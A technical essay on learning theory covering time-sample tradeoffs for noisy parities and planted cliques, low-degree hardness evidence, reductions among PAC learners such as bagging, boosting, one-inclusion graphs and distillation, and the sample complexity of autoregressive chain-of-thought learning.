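For k = 4, the number of examples is proportional to n²/D, so doubling D halves the examples but roughly squares the running time. In polynomial time, D must stay constant, so extra computation saves only a constant factor. A saving that grows with n requires D to grow too. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024) quotes the corresponding trade-off for proving that no secret fits the labels well: for k = 4, reducing the number of examples from n² to n^1.8 raises the time to 2^Õ(n^0.2), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

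Mao's theorem also covers only values of D up to 0.1 log n/log log n, which does not reach 3 until n has more than 60 digits. Its new contribution is the best possible dependence on noise. An earlier recovery algorithm by Basu and colleagues had nearly the same tradeoff between n and D, but the number of examples could grow as 1/(1 − 2η)^11 instead of 1/(1 − 2η)². At 40% noise, those factors are about 49 million and 25.

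### Planted cliques and sparse directions

In the planted clique problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair of n points is joined. Every pair within a secretly chosen group is then joined as well, making the group a clique, and the learner has to find it. With a million points, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 members, so the learner could in principle identify a slightly larger planted one. The known polynomial-time methods need a planted clique of around √n members, which is 1,000 in this case.

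With more runtime, a learner can find smaller cliques. Suppose it guesses six members correctly and keeps only the points joined to all of them. This keeps the rest of the clique but only about 1/64 of the other points, or roughly 15,625. In this smaller graph, the clique needs only about √15,625 = 125 members to be found. Each further guess reduces the required size by a factor of √2 and multiplies the time by up to n. With six guesses, there are already more than 10^33 possible sets to try.

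The same kind of tradeoff appears in sparse PCA, where extra runtime does save examples. Each example is a list of n numbers, and the data varies most along one hidden direction, which involves only k of the n coordinates. Searching all sets of k coordinates requires on the order of k log n examples, while the known fast methods need about k², for k up to about √n. Ding, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira found algorithms in between, which search smaller groups of ℓ coordinates and need roughly k²/ℓ examples and n^O(ℓ) time.

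In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet showed that, for one version of sparse PCA, a fast learner that needed far fewer than k² examples would also detect planted cliques much smaller than √n. So if cliques that small are hard to detect, the gap for sparse PCA is real.

### Evidence for the curves

Reductions like this are the best evidence available, but they are hard to construct because they must turn random instances of one problem into instances of another with exactly the right distribution. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that nobody can yet do this even between random 4-SAT and random 3-SAT, when the task is to prove that formulas with somewhat more than n clauses are unsatisfiable.

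Bangachev and colleagues give a reduction that transforms dense noisy parities over roughly k log n bits into k-sparse ones over n bits, keeping almost all of the examples and the same noise level. If the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is close to the best possible for dense parities, then learning k-sparse parities takes time n^k, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, however many examples the learner has. The reduction does not show how much more time a learner needs when it has fewer examples, and they leave open how to derive that tradeoff in this way.

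Evidence for the curve itself comes from studying polynomials in the entries of the data. A polynomial's advantage is the difference between its average value when there is a hidden signal and its average when there is none, divided by its standard deviation when there is none. According to the low-degree heuristic, if no polynomial of degree D has a large advantage, then no algorithm with running time around n^D can reliably detect the signal. Theorists can often calculate the best advantage exactly, so they have applied the heuristic to dozens of problems, including planted clique, sparse PCA and tensor PCA. Mao proved that polynomials of degree D fail on the sparse parity problem when the number of examples is well below the formula above. If the heuristic holds for that problem, the curve is optimal up to a constant factor for each k.

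The heuristic was not meant to cover every problem. Dense parities without noise have zero advantage up to a degree proportional to n, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Samuel Hopkins therefore conjectured in 2018 that the heuristic holds for problems with some random noise, which was supposed to rule out algebraic tricks, and enough symmetry that renaming the n points does not change the distribution.

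Buhai and colleagues disproved this conjecture with a construction based on error-correcting codes. A random polynomial with d coefficients takes independent random values at any d points, so a test that looks at only d values at a time cannot distinguish them from noise. But any d values determine the rest, and decoding algorithms can recover the polynomial even when many values are wrong. Buhai and colleagues hide such values in a random-looking graph. Polynomial tests of degree up to nearly n have zero advantage, so by the heuristic, detecting the signal should take nearly exponential time. Their algorithm detects it in time n^O(log n), mostly spent finding the few rows of the graph's matrix needed for decoding.

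That still left the heuristic's most common use, arguing that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In July 2026, Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* disproved the polynomial-time version too. The new example satisfies all of Hopkins's conditions, and the test takes only O(n²) steps, proportional to the size of the graph. The test multiplies entries of the matrix together in a fixed pattern and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the result has unusually low rank. The low rank persists after a small constant amount of noise.

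These counterexamples are artificial, and neither gives a faster algorithm for planted clique, sparse PCA or sparse parities at a constant noise rate. Buhai and colleagues still regard a small advantage as evidence of hardness. I would say only that a low-degree bound is a theorem about one large family of algorithms, and that it is least reliable as evidence of hardness when the problem has algebraic structure.

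Sparse parities have that structure, and at low noise some algorithms need fewer examples than low-degree bounds predict. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) improves one of these algorithms. Suppose k = 5, n = 1,000 and the noise rate is slightly below n^(−0.8), or 0.4%. Low-degree bounds suggest that detecting a secret takes about n^2.5 examples, or 32 million. Algorithms from 2024 need slightly more than n^1.8, or about 250,000 ignoring constants, and the new one needs slightly more than n^1.6, or about 63,000.

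The new algorithm sets aside n^0.8 of the positions, here about 250, and keeps the examples that contain exactly two positions outside this set. Each of these examples links its two outside positions. When the links form a loop, adding the examples in the loop cancels every outside position and leaves an equation in only the roughly 250 unknowns set aside. Gaussian elimination then finds a combination of such equations in which these unknowns cancel too. The combination uses so few examples that, at this noise rate, the sum of their labels still differs detectably from a coin flip.

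Sum-of-squares lower bounds, another standard source of evidence for computational hardness, have failed for dense parities. Sum-of-squares is a hierarchy of optimisation methods that need more computation at each level, and theorists often treat its limits as the limits of all efficient algorithms. Kothari and colleagues proved that it needs a level proportional to n on a family of noisy equations, which is usually read as 2^Ω(n) time. Their own algorithm handles the same equations in 2^O(n/log n) time.

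The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 also improve the sparse curve at the end with the fewest examples. For fixed k and a constant noise rate, a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables can express the condition that some secret makes at most a given number of errors on a constant times n examples. Given the running time that Brunner and colleagues quote, a learner can then find the best-fitting secret in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). On the earlier curve, so few examples required D proportional to n, which is no faster than exhaustive search. The same translation does not help with dense parities, because each example involves about n/2 positions and the formula needs on the order of n² variables. It also does not help with sparse parities at any practical size.

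## Reductions that move the work to prediction time

Exhaustive search for a noisy parity needs few examples but a great deal of computation. A learner normally does this computation once, during training, but it could instead do it when asked for a prediction. A reduction is a procedure that builds one learner out of another, which it calls as a subroutine. Some reductions keep the number of examples fixed and change only the timing of the computation, while others use extra computation so that they need fewer examples.

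### Storing the examples and rerunning the learner

The simplest reduction, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David described for ERM, stores the examples during training and runs the slow learner on them whenever a new input arrives. It works for any slow learner. If the learner makes random choices, the reduction also stores random bits and reuses them for every input.

Every query repeats the same computation on the same data and so produces the same hypothesis. The new predictor therefore gives the same output as the old one on every input, so it has the same test error and needs the same number of examples.

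The stored bits matter because PAC learning gives a guarantee about a single predictor. With new random bits for each query, different answers could come from different hypotheses. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, therefore define a predictor as a function of the data, the query and a fixed string of random bits. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, compares the change of view to currying, which turns a function of two inputs, here the training data and the query, into a function that takes the first and returns a function of the second.

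Suppose the slow learner trains in T steps and its hypothesis takes t steps per prediction. Training once and then answering Q queries takes T + Qt steps, while storing the training data and rerunning the learner for each query takes about Q(T + t). The two are equal for one query. For a million queries, rerunning takes almost a million times as many steps if T is much larger than Qt, the total number of prediction steps.

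For a noisy parity over 30 bits with 5% noise, 100 examples are enough for exhaustive search to find the secret parity with more than 99% confidence. The search takes about 107 seconds at a billion checks a second. A learner that runs the search once, during training, can then answer a million queries almost immediately, but one that reruns it for every query needs 3.4 years. The second learner could save its hypothesis after the first query, but it would then be doing ordinary training, only later. Postponing the work reduces the total only if no query ever comes, or if knowing the query makes the task easier.

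The definition of an efficient learner limits prediction time because of this reduction. Without that limit, a learner for pseudorandom functions with a 128-bit seed could store 1,870 examples, search all 2^128 seeds at every prediction, and still count as efficient. The gap for the SAT class would disappear too, because a fast learner could store a constant number of examples and solve the formula at prediction time. A polynomial limit still allows predictors that work through many steps before answering, as chain-of-thought language models do.

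Gyurik and Dunjko (2024), in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, show that a classical computer can leave the work of learning to a quantum predictor. It stores the examples and outputs a quantum circuit that runs a quantum learner on them. So if predictors may be quantum, classical training can efficiently learn everything that quantum training can. This reduction fails when the learner must identify a hypothesis from a fixed class, because it then has to search for that hypothesis during training.

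### Voting over several hypotheses

In the realizable case, ERM may choose any hypothesis that fits the examples, and a poor choice can multiply the number of examples needed by about ln(1/ε).

Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, and each hypothesis gives the label 1 to at most one of them. The true rule always answers 0. One ERM learner gives the label 1 to the first input on a fixed list that is missing from its training set. It is wrong on that input, so it makes no errors only if it has seen all billion inputs. Because many random draws repeat earlier ones, it needs about 25 billion examples to have a 99% chance of seeing every input.

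We can instead divide the examples into three equal sets, run the same learner on each, and take a majority vote of the three hypotheses. Each hypothesis may be wrong on one input, but the vote is wrong only if two of them are wrong on the same input. With N inputs, about 15N examples in total are enough for the vote to reach 99% confidence, or about 15 billion for a billion inputs. A single hypothesis needs about N(ln N + 4.6), so voting needs fewer examples only when N is above about 34,000.

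ERM could avoid the problem here by choosing the rule that always outputs 0. But Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, reports that for some classes every proper learner needs the extra logarithmic factor. A majority vote can avoid this limit because it need not belong to the class.

Hanneke's voting learner, the first to reach the optimal order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, trains many hypotheses on overlapping sets. It divides the examples into four parts and makes three collections, each containing the first part and a different two of the other three. Within each collection, it divides the first part again in the same way and keeps the rest whole, until too few examples remain to divide. It then runs ERM on every resulting set.

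The proof uses the parts left out of training. Suppose the hypotheses trained without part 2 tend to be wrong in some region of inputs. If inputs from that region are common enough to matter, part 2 contains examples of them. Hypotheses trained with part 2 fit those examples, so they are mostly correct in that region. The whole vote can be wrong only where many hypotheses of both types are wrong, which is rare.

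With 4^10 examples, or about a million, this learner trains 3^10 = 59,049 hypotheses and uses all of them for each prediction. Larsen proved that bagging, a standard method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, needs far fewer. Bagging draws each training set at random from the stored examples, with replacement, and takes a vote among the resulting hypotheses. For the same million examples and δ = 0.01, 345 hypotheses are enough to achieve the optimal order.

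In fact, three are enough. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that a vote among ERM hypotheses trained on three separate thirds of the data has the optimal expected error, up to a constant factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, extended this to the full PAC guarantee by showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error on n examples is at most

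10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The constant is so large that the result is informative only about growth rates. For rectangles in the plane, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 1.7 billion examples, while Blumer and colleagues' bound for a single ERM hypothesis requires about 5,130. The vote surely needs far fewer than 1.7 billion, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the vote to ERM on a dataset of ordinary size.

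Voting also cannot improve the order of growth in the agnostic case, where, as Ben-David and colleagues note, ERM already achieves the optimum.

### Boosting

The hypotheses in these votes are already good on their own. Boosting instead starts from a weak learner, whose hypotheses need only be slightly better than guessing, with error at most ½ − γ for some γ > 0. The weak learner must achieve this error bound for every distribution of inputs.

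AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, starts by weighting all training examples equally. In each round, it runs the weak learner on examples drawn according to the weights, then raises the weights of the examples the new hypothesis gets wrong. The final predictor is a weighted vote of all the hypotheses. After R rounds, it misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²R) of the training examples. With 100,000 examples and γ = 0.1, 576 rounds bring this fraction below 1/100,000, so the vote makes no training errors.

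Training therefore takes 576 calls to the weak learner, and after each call AdaBoost evaluates the new hypothesis on all 100,000 examples. Each prediction also requires evaluating all 576 hypotheses.

The rounds all reuse the same stored examples, but boosting still needs more of them than the size of the weak hypothesis class would suggest. Votes among hypotheses form a richer class than the hypotheses themselves. If the weak hypotheses have VC dimension d, the optimal number of examples is on the order of

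(d/γ² + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With γ = 0.1, the 1/γ² factor makes the term that depends on d a hundred times larger. Larsen shows that bagging combined with a version of AdaBoost reaches this optimum.

### An optimal learner that calls ERM on small sets

Bagging calls ERM on training sets that grow with the whole dataset, which is slow if ERM scales poorly with sample size. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, avoids this by using ERM as the weak learner in a boosting algorithm. When ERM is trained on 550d examples, where d is the VC dimension, it has error at most 1/20 with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d), whatever weights boosting puts on the data. This corresponds to γ = 9/20, so the 1/γ² factor is only about 5.

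The learner works like this:

1. It chooses a number of large overlapping subsets of the stored examples.
2. On each subset, it runs a version of AdaBoost that calls ERM on 550d examples at a time.
3. After each call, it measures the new hypothesis's weighted error on the subset. If the error is too high, it discards the hypothesis and draws another 550d from the same subset.
4. When the boosting has finished, it picks one hypothesis at random from each subset's vote.
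5. The final predictor is a majority vote among the hypotheses it has picked.

Step 3 needs no new data because the learner already knows the labels of the examples it is checking. For a subset of a million examples, 339 successful rounds are enough to ensure that, for each example, at least seven-eighths of the hypotheses are right.

Step 4 speeds up prediction by avoiding the need to consult every hypothesis from every subset. Høgsgaard proves that for almost all new inputs, a randomly chosen subset has at least a 3/4 chance of producing a vote in which at least 3/4 of the hypotheses are right. A hypothesis picked at random from a random subset is therefore right with probability at least 9/16. Because this is more than 1/2, a majority vote of enough independent picks is almost always right.

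The table compares the learners for m examples. For Høgsgaard's learner it gives only orders of growth, with δ held fixed.

| Learner | ERM calls in training | Examples per call | Hypotheses per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM | 1 | m | 1 |
| Hanneke | m^0.79 | about 2m/3 | m^0.79 |
| Larsen (bagging) | 18 ln(2m/δ) | at least 0.02m | 18 ln(2m/δ) |
| Majority of three | 3 | m/3 | 3 |
| Høgsgaard | ln(m/d) · ln m | 550d | ln(m/d) |

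In Høgsgaard's learner, each call also involves evaluating the new hypothesis on up to m examples. Apart from this evaluation, the running time of a call no longer depends on m, unless ERM itself is slower on some data than on others.

How much computation this saves depends on how ERM works. If ERM tries every labelling that the class can produce on its training set, then for d = 3 and a million examples, Høgsgaard's formulas give about 5 × 10^23 steps for bagging and 7 × 10^10 for the new learner, ignoring constants. The new learner can also save steps when ERM is the perceptron, a fast algorithm for halfspaces. Høgsgaard constructs a distribution in the plane on which bagging with the perceptron takes on the order of m² steps, because the perceptron has to go through a large training set about m times. The new learner runs the perceptron on only 1,650 examples at a time, so each pass is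 short and the total number of steps grows only slightly faster than m.

Since Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's proof, the majority of three has needed the least computation at inference of the voting learners. It still runs ERM on a third of the data, so Høgsgaard's learner keeps its advantage when ERM slows down sharply on large datasets.

### One-inclusion graphs

A voting learner fixes its hypotheses before it receives the query. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the one-inclusion graph predictor, which computes each prediction after it receives the query.

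Its error bound comes from a symmetry between the training examples and the query. If m training examples and one new input come from the same distribution, each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one. Suppose the task is to learn a rectangle in the plane, and the learner predicts with the tightest rectangle around the positive training examples. It can be wrong about the new input only if removing that input would shrink the tightest rectangle around all the positive examples among the m + 1. At most four inputs have this property, one for each side, so the probability of an error is at most 4/(m + 1).

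The predictor extends this argument to every class of finite VC dimension d:

1. Take the m training inputs together with the new one, and list all the ways in which the class can label them.
2. Make a graph with one node for each labelling, and join two nodes with an edge if they differ on exactly one input.
3. Give every edge a direction, so that no node has more than d outgoing edges.
4. Find the nodes that agree with the m known labels. If there is only one, output its label for the new input. If there are two, an edge joins them, and the predictor outputs the label from the node that the edge points to.

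In the example with a billion inputs, suppose all the training labels are 0 and the query is new. Two labellings are possible, the all-0 labelling and one with a 1 on the query. The whole graph is a star with the all-0 labelling at the centre. If every edge points to the centre, each outer node has one outgoing edge and the centre has none, so the predictor answers 0. If the edges pointed outwards, the predictor would be wrong about every new input when the true rule is always 0.

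Each edge leaving the true labelling's node corresponds to one error, which the predictor makes when the new input is the one on which the edge's two nodes differ. At most d edges leave that node, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 inputs, so the expected test error is at most d/(m + 1). The edges can be directed this way because the number of edges within any set of nodes is at most d times the number of nodes. Haussler and colleagues proved this link between the graph and the VC dimension, and *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) describes it.

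Each query takes an enormous amount of computation. For d = 10 and m = 1,000, the expected error is at most 1%, but the graph can have 2.7 × 10^23 nodes. The graph depends on the new input, so the predictor has to build a new one for each query.

A low expected error does not guarantee a low error with high probability. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) gives a class and a permitted choice of edge directions for which the test error is a constant with probability about 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. This is compatible with the bound on the average, because a large error with that probability adds only about 1/m to the average. Aden-Ali and colleagues addressed the problem by taking a vote among predictions that use the first m/2 examples, the first m/2 + 1, and so on up to m. For m = 1,000, this requires about 500 graphs per query.

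Daskalakis and Golowich reduce the computation by choosing the direction of one edge without building the graph. They start a random walk from each end of the edge, changing one random label at a time, and record how soon each walk reaches a labelling that the class cannot produce. The edge tends to point away from the end whose walk gets there sooner. The method only requires a way to check whether some hypothesis fits a given set of labels, without producing the hypothesis. Boosting then improves the resulting weak learner.

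This takes a polynomial number of yes-or-no questions, but the number of examples grows roughly as d³ instead of d. For d = 10, that is a hundredfold increase, ignoring logarithmic factors. Daskalakis and Golowich leave open whether a learner limited to such questions needs the extra examples.

Dughmi notes that ERM fails completely on some learnable classes with many labels, and that all known general-purpose learners for such problems use one-inclusion graphs. Daskalakis and Golowich prove that no finite number of calls to ERM is enough to learn some of these classes, so no reduction to ERM can replace the graphs for them.

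### From realizable to agnostic learning

A learner that requires perfect labels can also serve as a subroutine when no hypothesis fits the data. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, give a reduction with three steps:

1. Draw some inputs without labels, and a separate set of labelled examples.
2. Run the realizable learner on the unlabelled inputs once for every way in which the class can label them.
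3. Output the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the labelled examples.

One of the labellings in step 2 comes from the best hypothesis in the class, so its labels all agree with that hypothesis. When the realizable learner runs on this labelling, it probably outputs something close to the best hypothesis. Step 3 then finds a hypothesis that does about as well, without identifying which run used this labelling.

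For intervals on a line, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the tightest-interval learner needs 240 unlabelled inputs. Intervals can label these in 28,921 ways, so step 2 takes 28,921 fast runs. About 13,000 labelled examples are then enough to choose among the results, by the finite-class formula for the agnostic case. The number of labelled examples grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, so it stays moderate even with very many runs.

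In general, the reduction needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples, which is optimal apart from the factor ln(1/ε). Prediction takes no more computation than before, because the output is a single hypothesis from the original learner. All the extra computation happens during training, and it grows quickly with the VC dimension. For example, halfspaces in 100 dimensions can label a few thousand inputs in far too many ways to try them all.

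A fast reduction that worked for every class would make noisy parities quick to learn, because Gaussian elimination already learns parities quickly from perfect labels. Few theorists expect that to be possible. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that finding a nearly optimal halfspace is NP-hard for proper learners in the agnostic case, although halfspaces are easy to learn in the realizable case.

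### When a reduction needs more examples

A PAC guarantee concerns the random draw of the training set. Once the set is drawn, a learner can compute anything from it without more examples. A reduction therefore preserves sample complexity if all its calls use the same stored examples and its output has the same error guarantee as the original learner's. Storing the examples and rerunning the learner at prediction time meets both conditions, since the resulting predictor is the same function the original learner outputs.

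Calls that need fresh examples break the first condition. Suppose a learner has low expected error from n examples, as the one-inclusion predictor does, and we want low error with probability 1 − δ. The simplest method is to train it on about ln(1/δ) separate sets of n examples and test the results on held-out examples. Dughmi describes a method that reuses examples across the calls and needs only n plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε. With n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the first method takes about 4,600 examples and the second about 1,460, ignoring constants.

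A reduction can also reuse examples in a way that makes them less reliable. The algorithms for noisy parities do this when they add examples together, so the learner needs more of these sums to reach the same confidence.

A larger class of possible outputs can also increase the number of examples needed, as with the votes in boosting or the ANDs of clauses that replaced three-term DNF formulas. The gain in speed can justify the extra examples, but a reduction that needs them does not preserve sample complexity.

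Reusing examples across ERM calls does not by itself guarantee optimal error, so each way of sharing them needs its own proof. Before Hanneke's result, Hans Simon proposed a vote among three ERM hypotheses, trained on the first third of the data, the first two-thirds and all of it. Two of the hypotheses therefore get more data than they would if each were trained on a separate third. But Aden-Ali and colleagues found classes on which the vote's error exceeds the optimum by a factor of order log log(n/d), because the hypotheses share examples and tend to make the same errors.

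*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) studies learners that must stay accurate when an adversary alters the inputs. It reports that an existing reduction from agnostic to realizable learning loses logarithmic factors, and that a direct analysis avoids this loss.

### Training a cheap predictor to imitate an expensive one

The work can also move from prediction back to training. In distillation, a teacher predictor that needs a lot of computation labels new inputs, and a learner uses those labels to train a student predictor that needs less. Engineers use distillation to replace an ensemble of language models with a single model.

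Distillation needs only unlabelled inputs from the same distribution, because the teacher labels them. The student can be wrong on an input only if the teacher is wrong or the two disagree. If the teacher's test error is at most ε₁ and they disagree with probability at most ε₂, the student's test error is at most ε₁ + ε₂. When some student in a finite class G matches the teacher exactly, the finite-class formula applies with the teacher in place of the true rule, and ln(|G|/δ)/ε₂ unlabelled inputs are enough.

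Suppose that, for the noisy parity over 30 bits, the teacher reruns the exhaustive search for each query, which takes 107 seconds, and finds the right secret. Its labels are then free of noise, so the student can use Gaussian elimination. Forty random inputs determine the secret with probability above 99.9%. Labelling them takes about 71 minutes, after which the student can make a million predictions in almost no time. The teacher would need 3.4 years to make the same predictions. In general, distillation saves computation when future queries far outnumber the inputs the teacher has to label, provided that training the student takes little computation.

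Sometimes a fast predictor equivalent to the teacher exists, but the student cannot find it. If the teacher computes a pseudorandom function by searching for its 128-bit seed at every query, a predictor that stored the seed would be just as accurate and very fast. But a student trained only on the teacher's answers still has to solve the original learning problem, which stays hard even if the student can choose the inputs. To get the fast predictor, the learner has to extract the seed from the teacher's internal computation.

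For other teachers, no efficient equivalent exists. Blanc and colleagues cite a result by Robert Schapire that rules out efficient learning for any class containing rules too complex for polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses boosting. Suppose that for every distribution some small circuit predicted the rule with error at most ½ − γ. AdaBoost, run with all 2^n possible inputs as the training set, would then produce a vote that is right on every input after slightly more than n ln 2/(2γ²) rounds. For n = 100 and γ = 0.4, that takes 217 rounds. Because the vote combines one small circuit from each round, it is itself a polynomial-size circuit, which contradicts the assumption that no such circuit computes the rule.

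Gyurik and Dunjko describe a class that contains only one rule, so neither a quantum nor a classical learner needs data to identify it. The rule computes discrete logarithms. Given a, x and a prime p, it finds an exponent y such that a^y leaves remainder x when divided by p. A quantum learner can output a predictor that runs Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms quickly on a quantum computer. A classical learner cannot output any fast classical predictor for the rule if discrete logarithms are as hard for classical computers as cryptographers assume.

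## Predictors that work in steps

A predictor can also use more computation by applying one small rule many times. It adds each output to its input and applies the rule again, so the computation used at inference grows with the number of steps T while the rule stays the same size. Language models work this way, producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adding each one to the input for the next.

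*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses how hard it is to learn predictors that work in steps. Such a predictor uses a rule f that reads a string of tokens and outputs one token. It starts from a prompt x, appends f(x), applies f to the longer string, and continues for T steps. The last token is the answer, and the full sequence of T tokens is the chain of thought. The training examples contain only prompts and final answers in one version of the problem, and full chains in the other. In both versions, the test error counts only wrong final answers.

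### Short programs with long runtimes

If the class contains finitely many rules, the number of examples need not grow with T. Each rule produces one T-step predictor, so there are no more predictors than rules, and the finite-class formula gives the same number of examples for every T.

One example is the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table specifies the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and symbol. With ten states and three symbols, the table has 30 entries with 60 possible values each, so there are 60^30 possible machines. About 2,550 final answers are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

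The longer the machine runs, the larger a circuit generally has to be to compute the same answers in a single pass, and the sample bound for circuits grows with their size. A predictor that works in steps therefore has a much smaller sample bound than a single-pass one when the true rule is a short program that takes a long time to run.

The bound does not show how to find the machine. If the examples give only final answers, plain search has to go through about 2 × 10^53 tables. The learner can instead read the table off examples that include full chains, because each token records the new state, the symbol written and the move. To find which symbol the machine was reading, the learner looks back for the last token that wrote to the same place on the tape. Joshi and colleagues point out that attention performs this kind of lookup in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

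A chain of T steps contains T ordinary examples of the rule, each consisting of a string and its next token. If a fast algorithm can find a rule that fits ordinary examples, it can therefore learn from full chains in time polynomial in T. This is not guaranteed when the training data contains only final answers.

### When the number of examples grows with T

For infinite classes, the number of examples needed can depend on T. Suppose the tokens are bits and the rules have VC dimension d, so they can label N strings in at most (eN/d)^d ways. If the training data contains only final answers, a prompt could lead to any of up to 2^T strings along the way, so the answers to m prompts depend on how the rule labels up to m·2^T strings. This gives a sample bound that grows in proportion to dT. If the data contains full chains, only the mT strings that occur in them matter, and the bound grows as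 d log T.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a class that needs the factor T. Each rule contains a secret sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This class has VC dimension 1. Suppose T = 3 and the secret sequence is 000 followed by three unknown bits. After three steps, the prompt 0 leads to the first unknown bit, 00 to the second and 000 to the third. These bits can take any values, so the three-step predictors have VC dimension at least 3. In general, the VC dimension of the T-step predictors is exactly T. A single full chain from the prompt 000 contains all three unknown bits.

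For other classes, the number of examples needed grows more slowly with the number of steps, T. Hanneke and colleagues show that when the learner sees only final answers, essentially every natural growth rate between constant and linear, such as √T, occurs for some class. They also prove that when the learner sees the full chains, every class of finite VC dimension can be learned from a number of examples that does not grow with T.

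Their bound had an extra factor that can be exponential in d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this factor with a learner based on one-inclusion graphs, but that learner takes far too much computation to run. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) then reached a bound of the same order for binary tokens by bagging, with several rules voting at each step. With δ = 0.01, 18 rules are enough for T = 1,000 steps, and 28 are enough for a million.

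The vote helps because a single rule has to be right at every step, and for some classes the error of a single rule that fits the data grows with log T. In a vote, different rules can err at different steps, as long as most are right at each step. Voting therefore removes a factor of log T from the number of examples needed, but takes eighteen times as much computation at inference. Altabaa and colleagues also show how to distil the vote into one rule, which avoids the extra computation.

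The table gives the growth rates for fixed ε and δ. The third row uses the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts examples one at a time. In the last row, each step can use a different rule, so the learner has to learn T rules. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies this case.

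| Training data | Condition | Examples needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | finite class | log of the number of rules |
| Final answers | VC dimension d | dT |
| Final answers | Littlestone dimension L | L log T |
| Full chains | VC dimension d, any rule that fits | d log T |
| Full chains | VC dimension d, vote among such rules | d |
| Full chains | VC dimension d, a separate rule for each step | about dT |

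Linear thresholds, which compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a fixed number, illustrate several rows of the table. There are only 2^O(d²) different rules of this kind, so on the order of d² final answers are enough for any T, compared with on the order of d full chains. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether this difference was real. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that it is when T is at least d². They store a table of arbitrary labels in the binary digits of the weights and build a rule that reads out the digits one by one. Their lower bound on the VC dimension is d²/3024², which exceeds d only when d is above nine million, so it does not establish the difference for thresholds of ordinary size.

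The difference in training time is much larger. Linear programming finds a suitable threshold in polynomial time when given full chains, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner succeeds with final answers alone, because repeated thresholds can simulate circuits that are hard to learn.

### Parity with labels for each step

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) introduced the argument that intermediate labels make hard problems easy. Its main example is the parity of a secret half of the input bits. Gradient methods, like statistical query learners, struggle to learn this parity from final answers alone.

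Suppose each example has 60 bits and the answer is the parity of 30 of them, but the learner isn't told which 30. Each example also has labels for the running parity. The first label is the parity of the first two of those 30 bits, the next one adds the third, and so on up to the 29th label, which is the answer. Each label is then the parity of only two bits that the learner can already see.

A learner can test every pair of visible bits against each label. There are 79,344 pairs over all 29 steps. A wrong pair matches the label on a random input half the time, so 23 examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong pairs with 99% confidence. This takes fewer than two million checks.

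With final answers alone, no learner can reliably identify the secret from fewer than 57 examples, because there are about 10^17 possible secrets and each answer gives at most one bit of information. Gaussian elimination needs about 67. A learner that can use elimination needs about two-thirds fewer examples with the intermediate labels, 23 instead of 67, but the labels hardly affect whether it can feasibly solve the problem. Those 23 examples, however, contain 667 labels, about ten times as many as the 67 final answers.

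Intermediate labels matter far more for gradient methods. Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels a simple recurrent network learns the parity in a polynomial number of gradient updates, while without them full gradient descent needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model, on the parity of 32 bits. It learned easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

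At each step, the network receives the correct earlier labels during training but its own earlier outputs at prediction time. Errors can therefore accumulate, but the final error is at most the sum of the errors at the separate steps. With 29 steps and an error of 0.1% at each, the final error is at most 2.9%.

Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function that a polynomial-time program can compute, by labelling the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the function. These functions include pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can learn from final answers alone. But the labels have to come from someone who can already carry out the computation, which for a pseudorandom function requires knowing the seed.

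Labels cost money, so Malach asks how few steps are enough and calls this number the length complexity. Using parities of six bits instead of two cuts the chain in the example from 29 labels to 6. But the learner then has to choose among 50 million groups of six for the first label, instead of 1,770 pairs. In general, steps of k bits shorten the chain by a factor of about k, but the computation that gradient methods need grows exponentially with k.

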